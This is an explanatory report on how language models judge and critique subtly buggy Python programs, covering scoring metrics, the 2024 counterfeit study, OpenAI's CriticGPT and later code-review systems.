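# Detecting subtle bugs in correct-looking Python programs with language models

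## What the checker is asked to do and how it is scored

A language model is a computer system that learns to continue text from large amounts of it, including program code. People use these models to write programs and, increasingly, to review them. In the simplest kind of review, the model is given a program and an English description of what it must do, and answers whether the program does it by reading the code without running it.

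Programs that run and look sensible but are wrong are hard to check. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers*, Jin and Chen (2026) argue that this problem matters in practice because many real code reviews take place without thorough tests or a formal statement of requirements, so the reviewer has to judge the code against a paragraph of prose. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) approach the same task from AI safety. They collect solutions with known errors, in programming and other subjects, to test methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let people check the work of AI systems even when direct checking is too difficult or expensive.

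The English description is the *specification*, the model that judges the program is the *checker*, and its answer, correct or faulty, is the *verdict*.

### A bug one character long

A specification might ask for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and a whole number k and returns how many elements of the list are at least k. A correct Python function loops through the list and adds one to a total for each element that qualifies.

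```python
def count_at_least(xs, k):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x >= k:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A faulty copy has `if x > k:` in place of `if x >= k:`, so it doesn't count elements equal to k.

Both versions are valid Python. A *syntax error*, such as a missing colon after the condition, breaks Python's grammar, so the file won't run. A program with a *semantic fault* is grammatical but computes something other than what the specification requires. If the task were to count the elements greater than k, the version with `>` would be correct, so nobody can find this fault by looking at the code alone.

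A *subtle bug* is a semantic fault in a program that parses, runs and looks right but gives a wrong result on some valid input. An *inserted bug* is a subtle bug that a person, a model or a mechanical rule put into a working program on purpose.

Deleting an equals sign turns the correct function into the faulty one. Their *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, is therefore one, the minimum for two different texts. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced this character-level version of edit distance in 1965.

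On the list [1, 5, 9] with k = 4, both functions return 2, so the faulty one passes the test. On [1, 4, 9] with the same k, the correct function returns 2 and the faulty one returns 1. The results always differ by the number of times k occurs in the list. A *revealing input* is a valid input on which the faulty program and a correct one give different results, so the revealing inputs here are exactly the lists that contain k.

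How likely is a tester to hit one by luck? Suppose k lies somewhere between 1 and 100, and the tester draws five elements independently and uniformly from the same range. Each element differs from k with probability 0.99, and all five do with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.951. One random test therefore reveals the bug with probability

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

which is about 4.9%. Ten such tests involve fifty draws, and 1 − 0.99^50 is about 0.395. So ten random tests find the bug about 39.5% of the time and miss it the other three times in five. The tester needs 14 tests for better than even odds and 60 for a 95% chance. If the numbers run from 1 to a million instead, a single test has roughly one chance in 200,000.

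These odds apply to someone testing blindly. A tester who suspects the boundary needs only one test, any list containing k. A reader who compares "at least" with `>` can find the bug without a test, and the checker's job is to read this way. This is easy in the counting function but can be harder in a longer program with a loosely worded specification, where the phrase that matters and the operator that contradicts it can be far apart.

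Edit distance is a poor guide to how often a program fails. Replacing `>=` with `<=` is still an edit of distance one, but it makes the function count the elements that are at most k. A five-element list that doesn't contain k can't have equal numbers of elements above and below k, so the function gives a wrong answer for every such list, and more than 95% of the random tests expose the bug. Whether a small edit makes a bug harder for a model to detect is a separate, empirical question.

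### Why passing the tests settles so little

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its *test coverage*, the share of the program that the tests execute. Line coverage counts the lines executed, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so covering an `if` fully requires one case where its condition is true and one where it is false. The list [5, 9] with k = 4 executes every line of the counting function, but the condition is never false. Restoring 1 to the front of the list brings both kinds of coverage to 100%, yet the faulty function still passes. Coverage shows that a line ran, but not whether the values used could distinguish a correct line from a faulty one.

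Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, addresses this weakness directly. A tester makes small mechanical changes to a working program, such as swapping `>` for `>=`, swapping plus for times, or deleting a statement, and then runs the tests on each changed copy, called a mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the share of mutants killed measures the quality of the tests.

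The faulty counting function is such a mutant. To kill it, a test has to execute the changed comparison, the comparison has to give a different result from the original, and that difference has to affect the final result. Any non-empty list executes the comparison, and nothing later in the function corrects a wrong total. The only difficulty is making the comparison give a different result, which requires an element equal to k.

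Some mutants are not faulty. In a loop that finds the largest of several whole numbers, changing `if x > best` to `if x >= best` makes the loop also replace the current best with an equal number, so the result stays the same. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and recognising one can take a lot of work even in a small program.

Experiments that insert bugs by mechanical rule can label a harmless edit "faulty", which counts against a checker that rightly accepts the program. Conversely, a program labelled "correct" only because it passed tests may still contain a bug, and a checker that finds the bug is scored as raising a false alarm. The faulty counting function, for example, would have passed ten random tests about 60% of the time.

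### The question put to the checker

The wording of the question varies both between and within experiments. Jin and Chen (2026) used three prompts on the same programs. The shortest asks "Does the code meet the requirement?" and allows only yes or no. Another asks for a verdict and then a brief explanation. The longest asks for a verdict and, if the verdict is no, a justification that refers to particular lines or behaviours, followed by a repaired program. It also tells the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds), so that it doesn't reject a program for these irrelevant reasons.

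Recchia and colleagues had the model classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify any errors it found. Jin and Chen found that prompts asking for explanations and repairs can make a model reject more correct code.

A checker can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might call the faulty counting function "faulty" on the grounds that it crashes on an empty list, when in fact it correctly returns 0. Recchia and colleagues therefore use two separate scores where they can. One records whether the verdict matches the true label, and the other records whether the error the model describes is the one human experts described. For the plain version of their programming task, they report only the verdict score because they had no reference descriptions of the bugs. A detection in that setting shows that the checker rejected a faulty program, but not whether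 it found the bug.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the scores built from them

With two kinds of program and two possible verdicts, there are four outcomes.

| | Verdict: faulty | Verdict: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is faulty** | detection | miss |
| **Program is correct** | false alarm | correct acceptance |

The *detection rate* is the number of detections divided by the number of faulty programs. The *false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct programs. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither changes when a researcher adds more correct or faulty programs of the same kind to the set.

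Three other scores are common, and all of them mix the rows:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- *Precision* is the share of the programs judged faulty that really are faulty.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low.

Written out in counts,

F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + false alarms + misses).

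Correct acceptances appear nowhere in this formula.

Precision and F1 can change greatly with the proportion of faulty programs, even for the same checker. On 500 faulty and 500 correct programs, a checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% makes 450 detections and 100 false alarms, for a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.86. If only 20 of the 1,000 programs are faulty, which is perhaps closer to what a reviewer of mostly sound code would meet, it makes 18 detections and 196 false alarms. Precision falls to 8% and F1 to 0.15. Accuracy falls only from 85% to 80%, but a checker that accepts every program would reach 98% on the second set.

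### A checker that rejects everything

The opposite habit, judging all or nearly all programs faulty, is the *always-fail verdict*. It is a useful test of the scores because such verdicts give no information about any particular program.

After Recchia and colleagues left out the items they considered unreliable, their programming set had 317 faulty and 316 correct programs. A checker that fails every program would detect all 317 faulty ones and raise 316 false alarms. With "faulty" as the class to find, its accuracy and precision would both be 317/633, or 50.1%, its detection rate would be 1, and its F1 would be 634/950, or 0.667. A coin toss would get a lower F1, about 0.5, although neither method gives any information about which programs are faulty.

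F1 also treats the two classes differently, so it depends on which one is called "positive", meaning the class that the checker is supposed to find. The definitions above made "faulty" positive, which is the natural choice when the goal is to find bugs. If "correct" is positive instead, precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the checker accepts. The always-fail checker accepts nothing, so its recall is 0, its precision is 0 divided by 0, and its F1 is 0 by convention.

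| Score on 317 faulty and 316 correct programs | Rejects everything | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| F1, "faulty" positive | 0.667 | 0 |
| F1, "correct" positive | 0 | 0.666 |

An F1 of about 0.67 can thus come from a checker that rejects every program or one that accepts every program, depending on which class counts as positive, which may be stated only once in a paper. The detection and false-alarm rates reveal the problem, because the difference between them is zero for both checkers, as it is on average for a coin toss.

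### Reading papers that count the other way

Papers can treat either class as positive, and the choice changes what the standard terms mean. Jin and Chen's 2026 paper treats "correct" as positive, so a "false negative" is a correct program that the checker rejected, and a "false positive" is a faulty program that it accepted. With the shortest prompt, on a version of HumanEval (a widely used set of small programming tasks) that contains bugs, they report a false-positive rate of 2.44% and a false-negative rate of 26.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This means that the model detected 97.6% of the faulty programs and raised false alarms on 26.2% of the correct ones. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "bug found" would wrongly conclude that it missed about a quarter of the faulty programs and rarely flagged correct code.

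Recchia and colleagues also treat correct solutions as the positive class. Any specificity they report is therefore the detection rate, the share of incorrect solutions that the checker recognises, and one minus their recall is the false-alarm rate.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) gave models only correct programs and measured the share that each model accepted. One minus that share is the false-alarm rate. The score doesn't measure how often a model detects bugs, so a model that accepted every program would have scored 100%. Jin and Chen's 2026 paper makes it possible to measure both rates by pairing a correct program with a faulty one under the same requirement.

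An F1 score on its own cannot be turned back into the two rates, because many different combinations produce the same value. F1 and accuracy together are enough, provided that the paper names the positive class and gives the number of programs of each kind. Accuracy gives the total number of wrong verdicts, E, and rearranging the formula for F1 gives

correct verdicts on the positive class = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)).

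For the always-fail checker with "faulty" as positive, E is 316, and the formula recovers the 317 detections from the unrounded F1. The method is less reliable when F1 is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a very small number and rounding in the published score can change the result a lot.

This report gives results as detection rates and false-alarm rates where the source allows the conversion. If a source supports only one of the two, the report gives only that one. A high detection rate without a false-alarm rate could come from a checker that rejects every program.

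## Models judging near-correct programs they wrote themselves: the counterfeit study of 2024

Language models write many programs that run and look right but are wrong, so researchers can collect subtle bugs without asking anyone to insert them. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected such programs from the code models of 2023 and early 2024, then asked models to judge them, predict their outputs and repair them. Apart from GPT-4, the models tended to accept whatever program they were asked to judge.

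### How a program becomes a counterfeit

A model writes a program in small pieces, choosing each one at random according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely piece. Gu and colleagues used a moderate temperature of 0.6, so they mostly got programs to which the model gave a fairly high probability. They separated the correct programs from the wrong ones, used a weak check to remove the obvious failures, and called the wrong programs that remained *counterfeits*.

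The programs came from Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, three families of openly available code models. The researchers used three sets of problems and a different check for each:

- For HumanEval, with 164 short tasks, they drew 200 programs per task. A counterfeit had to pass more than 10% of the tests in EvalPlus, a larger test collection for the same tasks.
- For LeetCode, they took 130 job-interview problems and again drew 200 programs for each. A counterfeit had to finish in time without crashing and give a wrong answer.
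- For ODEX, with 479 tasks that use Python libraries such as pandas, they drew 50 programs per task. A counterfeit only had to parse and be under 500 characters long.

The ODEX check is by far the weakest. A program that crashes on every input can pass it, so some ODEX counterfeits may not be subtle.

For each problem with enough programs of both kinds, the researchers kept five correct programs and five counterfeits. This gave them 12 balanced sets of 360 to 1,190 programs, on which random guessing would be right half the time.

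One of their examples has the specification "Given a list of distinct strings, check if any two have the same length." With the names changed, the counterfeit amounts to this:

```python
def any_equal_lengths(words):
    if not words:
        return False
    for first, second in zip(words, words):
        if len(first) == len(second):
            return True
    return False
```

The call `zip(words, words)` pairs each string with itself rather than with the other strings, so the first comparison always succeeds and the function returns `True` for every non-empty list. This is correct for `["aa", "b", "ccc", "dd"]` but wrong for `["a", "bb", "ccc"]` and any other non-empty list whose strings all have different lengths. The specification gives these two lists as examples, so a person who works through the second one will find the bug quickly.

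### Judging a program against its specification

In the first task, the checker read a specification and a program and decided whether the program was correct for all inputs, including hidden tests. The researchers prompted it to reason step by step and showed it two solved cases. For HumanEval, one of these cases explained almost the same bug as above, a loop that compares each string with itself. For the open models, the researchers took the majority verdict of ten attempts.

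The published counts convert into these detection and false-alarm rates, with the detection rate first:

| Checker | HumanEval, programs by Code Llama 7B | LeetCode, programs by DeepSeek-Coder 33B | ODEX, programs by DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 46% / 32% | 2% / 1% | 32% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 30% / 6% | 23% / 13% | 36% / 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 43% / 20% |
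| GPT-4 | 81% / 13% | 84% / 34% | 88% / 30% |

(The names include the model's size, so 34B means 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

The first three checkers missed more than half of the counterfeits in every set. On LeetCode, Code Llama 34B detected 4 of 230 counterfeits, and Code Llama 7B accepted all 460 programs, both correct and faulty. The false-alarm rates in these rows are low only because these checkers rarely rejected anything.

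GPT-4 was clearly different, detecting more than 80% of the counterfeits in all three sets. Gu and colleagues describe it as free of the bias towards accepting programs, but on two of the sets it leaned towards rejecting them. It judged 59% of the LeetCode programs and 59% of the ODEX programs faulty when only half were, and it rejected 79 of the 230 correct LeetCode programs.

The researchers also read through the mistakes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that some came from misreading the specification. In one task, the function must check whether every opening bracket in a string has a corresponding closing bracket, but the counterfeit only checks that the string contains equal numbers of each. It returns `True` for "><<>", which the specification lists with the answer `False`. GPT-3.5 accepted the program, although it correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one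 when asked to write the function itself.

Other mistakes were less obvious. One LeetCode task involves finding whole numbers i for which the digits of i² can be cut into pieces that add up to i. The number 36 qualifies because 36² = 1296 and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. The counterfeit stops as soon as the running total reaches i, even if there are digits left. For 37, whose square is 1369, it gets 1 + 36 = 37, leaves out the 9 and wrongly counts 37 as a solution. GPT-4 judged this program correct.

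GPT-4 sometimes found a bug and then excused it. One program counts the consonants in each word but recognises only lowercase letters. GPT-4 pointed this out, then accepted the program on the assumption that the input would be lowercase. But the specification's examples contain the word "Mary", and the program gets one of them wrong. The verdict counts as a miss even though GPT-4's explanation identifies the bug.

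### Predicting the output

A checker can miss a bug because it misunderstands the specification or because it misreads the code. The second task removed the specification, so the model saw only a program and an input and had to give the output. The researchers instructed it to follow the code even if the function was incorrect. They used short programs from HumanEval and LeetCode and excluded any that needed difficult arithmetic or many steps.

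DeepSeek-Coder 33B predicted between 60% and 68% of the outputs correctly on the HumanEval sets, but only 33% and 38% on the two LeetCode sets. The main result, which these averages hide, is that models did much better on inputs where the counterfeit gives the right answer than on inputs that reveal its bug. On the revealing inputs, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, in some cases more often than the real output.

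Many of the wrong answers were the one value that the programmer had intended. This is better evidence than a low score would be, because we would expect the wrong answers to be scattered if inputs that reveal the bug were simply harder.

GPT-4 did this less often, though it still did it. One program should sort the elements in even positions of a list and leave the others where they are. Slightly rearranged, it amounts to this:

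```python
def sort_even(items):
    evens = sorted(items[::2])
    odds = items[1::2]
    result = []
    for pair in zip(evens, odds):
        result.extend(pair)
    return result
```

For [1, 2, 3], `evens` is [1, 3] and `odds` is [2]. Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so the function pairs 1 with 2, drops the 3 and returns [1, 2]. GPT-4 worked through this correctly, including `zip` stopping early, but then answered [1, 2, 3], which is what a correct program would return.

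Even without the specification, a model can infer what a correct program would return. The function's name gives a strong hint, and comments can give more. In another case, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the comments instead of the code. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the tasks and their solutions in training. Either way, the model's expectation of what the code should do competes with what is written there. A model checking the code with the specification has even more reason to expect correct behaviour.

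### Repairing the program

For the third task, the model received a counterfeit and its specification and was told only that the program failed some hidden tests. It had to explain the fault and write a corrected version. The researchers sampled 50 repairs for each counterfeit and compared their success rate with the same model's rate when writing programs from scratch. A model can ignore the faulty program and start again, so repair should succeed at least as often.

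Repairing a counterfeit usually worked less well than making a fresh attempt. Across six pairings of a model with a problem set, repair beat a fresh attempt on 84 of 404 problems. Repair did best with DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where it beat a fresh attempt on 35 of 81 problems. On LeetCode, 19% of that model's repairs worked, while its fresh attempts at the same problems succeeded 49% of the time. Having the counterfeit in the prompt apparently made the model more likely to repeat the same mistake. The researchers didn't run this test on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

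### What this meant for checking one's own code

Many systems of the time had a model generate several programs and then choose or revise them using its own verdicts. Such self-checking would have helped DeepSeek-Coder 33B only a little on HumanEval, where it rejected 73 of 295 counterfeits and 17 of 295 correct programs that it had written. Keeping only the programs it accepted would have left 500, of which 278 were correct, raising the correct share from 50% to 56%. When GPT-4 instead checked programs written by a weaker model, Code Llama 7B, its verdicts would have raised the share from 50% to 82%, but would also have discarded 46 of 345 correct programs.

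Gu and colleagues found no sign that models are especially blind to their own mistakes, even though a model gives those mistakes a high probability when it writes them. DeepSeek-Coder 33B judged 59% of its own HumanEval set correctly and between 57% and 63% of the sets that other models wrote. Stronger models didn't produce more convincing counterfeits, and models were no better at judging programs for problems they could usually solve. The researchers advised caution with self-checking, especially without outside feedback, such as test results.

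### The limits of the study

Gu and colleagues say that a person could easily recognise many of the counterfeits as wrong, because the programs only had to pass weak checks. This makes the models' failures more striking, but a model that scores well on these programs might still miss bugs that would fool a careful reader.

The labels are also imperfect. HumanEval's specifications can be vague, and the researchers considered its original tests too weak and the EvalPlus tests too strict. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the original tests and at least 95% of the EvalPlus tests, so some programs labeled correct may contain rare bugs. The published verdict counts for HumanEval also cover fewer programs than the table of set sizes lists (690 against 870 for Code Llama 7B).

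All the counterfeits came from open models, and for budget reasons GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged only some of the sets. On the project page for *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, the researchers therefore limit the claim of "very shallow understanding" to open-source models and say that GPT-4 has a much better understanding. The study does not show how GPT-4 would judge its own counterfeits. The researchers also left open whether programs that a model gets wrong by itself differ from programs into which someone has inserted a bug.

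### What has changed with reasoning models

Later studies use other programs, so their scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024. Still, the best models have become much better at judging code. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) compared 26 models as judges and found that "thinking" models, which reason through a problem at length before answering, clearly beat the others. The small Qwen3-8B could outperform models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specially as judges. All the models' verdicts remained noticeably random.

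Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the counterfeit test in *Beyond the Verdict*. They collected 900 C++ programs that five language models and five human programmers had written for problems from the 2026 USACO contests. A third of the programs were correct. Without running any code, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 94.4% of the programs for easier problems and 90.8% of those for harder ones. On the easier problems, it detected 93% of the faulty programs and rejected 3% of the correct ones. On the harder problems, it detected about 96% of the faulty programs but rejected about 20% of the correct ones.

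Not all smaller models have kept up. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, scored 64.6% on the harder problems when it couldn't run code, slightly below the 66.7% that a checker would score on this set by rejecting every program. It accepted only about a quarter of the correct programs, while the open models in 2024 were biased toward accepting programs.

Finding an input that exposes a bug is a stricter test of a model than judging whether the program is correct. In early 2025, *Can Language Models Falsify?* used 324 incorrect solutions to algorithmic problems and concluded that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem. By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had reported that GPT-5.5 found a valid bug-exposing input for 92% of the faulty programs on their harder problems.

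Progress on predicting outputs looks less secure. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) made small changes to the inputs of short programs and rewrote the programs without changing their meaning. Most models did slightly worse, and GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) changed what familiar keywords meant and gave models the new rules. Reasoning step by step, Qwen2.5 32B correctly predicted 89% of the variables' final values under the normal rules and 39% under the new ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found that open coding models also relied on learned patterns. Counterfeits present much the same difficulty, because the model has to follow the code in front of it despite a strong expectation of what it does.

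Later research has given less support to the finding that models treat their own work like anyone else's. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but not code. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having them checked by a model from another family. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

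Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate a code patch as more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presents the same patch afresh. They also found that longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove the difference. Gu and colleagues always presented the programs afresh, so their test couldn't have shown this effect.

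## Critics trained on bugs that people inserted: OpenAI's CriticGPT

Gu and colleagues collected bugs that models had made themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid people to insert bugs into model-written code. They used the results to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in programs.

OpenAI wanted the critic for its own training process. It had trained ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes ChatGPT towards answers the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a bug, this process rewards faulty code.

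CriticGPT reads a request and a program and writes a *critique* instead of giving a verdict. The critique quotes parts of the program and comments on each. The researchers count a bug as caught only if the critique describes it.

### How people inserted the bugs

The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each started with a request and a program from ChatGPT's training data, then did three things:

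1. They edited the program to introduce a subtle bug.
2. They described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
3. They ran a language-model critic on the program to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it didn't, they tried a trickier bug.

In one example, the request is for a function that makes a list of n lists.

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
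```

The contractor changed the last line to `return [[]] * n`. The original creates n separate empty lists, but the new version creates one empty list and refers to it n times, so an item added at one position appears at every position. For n = 3, both functions return `[[], [], []]`. A test that only compares the returned values will pass for every n, because the bug appears only when code modifies one of the inner lists.

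The researchers didn't strictly enforce the third step, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both models and the researchers to find. They also replaced the critic twice, so some bugs were meant to get past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT. This selection puts the models at a disadvantage in any comparison with people, since nobody checked whether a second person would also miss the bugs.

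### The description as an answer key

Raters find it hard to judge a critique of a program they don't fully understand. They may not be able to verify an obscure claim or notice what the critique has left out, and they may prefer whichever critique is better written. The contractor's description of the bug makes judging much easier, because raters can check whether a critique mentions that bug.

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from their own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed another serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". They also rated each critique's overall quality.

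Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about the other questions. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code, and these did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people scored this comparison. The researchers suspect that the raters' disagreements gave the reward model a poor signal.

The remaining training resembled ChatGPT's. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and a standard reinforcement-learning method then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as the trained critic.

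The researchers also trained models to answer only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So when one model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer, a similar model asked to write a critique may still catch the bug.

### CriticGPT, ChatGPT and human reviewers

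For the comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and look things up. They took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On programs with inserted bugs, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The paper gives the shares of bugs caught only in a bar chart. The researchers think the humans caught fewer bugs mainly because people working alone made fewer comments, then because they sometimes didn't know the relevant library, and lastly because some of the bugs were very hard. They add that some people could surely beat the models.

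The second test set contained naturally occurring bugs from ChatGPT's answers. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and described a clear problem. These bugs were easier to find and less severe than the inserted ones, and the set can't include bugs that people overlook, since a person had already found every one. CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller here:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | First one preferred | 69% interval |
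|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide as these but would still exclude 50%, the value for no difference. The results are preferences between whole critiques and don't show how many bugs anyone caught. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the last result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time, which is easy to misread as a detection rate.

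### Searching for a longer or a more careful critique

A critic can write many different critiques of the same program. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search called *Force Sampling Beam Search*, which produces 28 critiques and chooses one:

1. The search inserts the characters that open a quotation, which forces the critic to quote some of the code and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four critiques.
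2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search opens a new quotation at the end of each, and the critic continues each one in four ways. This gives eight longer critiques, and the search again keeps the best two.
4. Two more rounds of eight bring the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28.

From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quotations,

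where λ is a number that the researchers set. Suppose one critique has two quotations and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five quotations and a score of 0.4. The longer one wins if 0.4 + 5λ is greater than 1.0 + 2λ, which happens when λ is above 0.2. A higher λ therefore favours thorough critiques, even if the reward model likes them less.

The researchers tried four settings of λ, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quotations per critique. They used the setting that averaged four for their main results. With more quotations, the critic missed fewer serious problems but made more spurious claims. Users can change λ without retraining the critic, but the researchers didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data at each setting, which was too expensive.

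Without the search, CriticGPT made few false claims but could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. It had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### Caught bugs and invented problems

A critic can catch more bugs just by making more comments. If each comment has an independent one-in-five chance of describing the known bug, a critic that makes one comment catches it 20% of the time, and a critic that makes five catches it 67% of the time. The second critic is no better than the first, and on average four of its five comments are still about something else.

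A score that records only whether the critic found the real bug doesn't account for irrelevant or false criticisms. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT correctly identifies that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would pass. It also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, although the request never mentions writing. In a critique of an encryption program, at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a problem that doesn't exist.

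McAleese and colleagues therefore measured invented problems and nitpicks as well. Both were much more common in the models' critiques than in those written by people, although CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT. But every program in the two test sets contained a known bug, so these results don't show how often the models raise false alarms on correct programs.

The nearest substitute comes from ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters worked without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers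 that CriticGPT had objected to.

### People and critics working together

In the team experiments, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT, though more than people working without it. On naturally occurring bugs, they combined thoroughness and accuracy better than CriticGPT did at any search setting. The contractors seem to have helped mostly by removing bad comments.

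In a harder experiment, critiques didn't significantly help contractors tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The researchers paired solutions to difficult programming-contest problems so that one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques came from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search. This experiment is closer than the others to judging whether a program is correct, because one program in each pair was correct and the tests determined which.

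### The limits of CriticGPT

The programs were short. The tampered training answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the critic couldn't look through a larger project. The work also focused on bugs that a reviewer can point to in one place, while real mistakes can be spread over many parts of a program. The inserted bugs differed from those models make naturally, and the researchers suggested training models to insert more realistic ones.

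OpenAI also reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a problem that the critic had invented. A critic can therefore introduce errors into the training data it was meant to improve. The study didn't test whether a model trained with the critic's help writes better code.

### Trained reviewers since 2024

OpenAI's next published reviewer was part of GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and they deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want a comment to be worth more than it costs:

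P × saving − checking cost − (1 − P) × false-alarm cost > 0,

where P is the probability that the comment is correct. Rearranged, P has to exceed (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost). If checking a comment and dealing with a false alarm each cost five minutes, a bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting when P is above 15%. For a bug that would waste ten minutes, P has to be above 67%.

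The reviewer commented on 36% of the *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes) written entirely by OpenAI's Codex system. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. These figures give a rough idea of how useful the comments were but don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues chart precision and recall for several settings but don't give the exact values.

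False alarms remain a common complaint about review tools, and *SWR-Bench* (2025) concluded that they severely limited adoption of the tools it tested. False alarms can also mislead another model. In *CIVER* (2026), accurate reviews raised a repair system's success rate on 121 software issues by 32 percentage points, to 93%, while false reviews lowered it by 8 points.

The best general models now find many known bugs in real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests, half with bugs that people had found before accepting the change and half with bugs found later. Claude Opus 5 described 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change, it caught 48.3% with its first comment and 86.0% with its first ten. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms.

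Claude and the original human reviewers together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure combines separate reviews and doesn't measure how people perform when working with the model. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which expert developers given model-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional severe ones, and saved no time.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions for reviewing code but no special training as a critic. The faulty programs were short Python functions that passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. The model read each program eight times, and an objection in any reading counted as a rejection. It detected 30.0% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings by three groups of models raised these rates to 48.2%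 and 36.0%, which narrowed the gap between them from 14 to about 12 percentage points.

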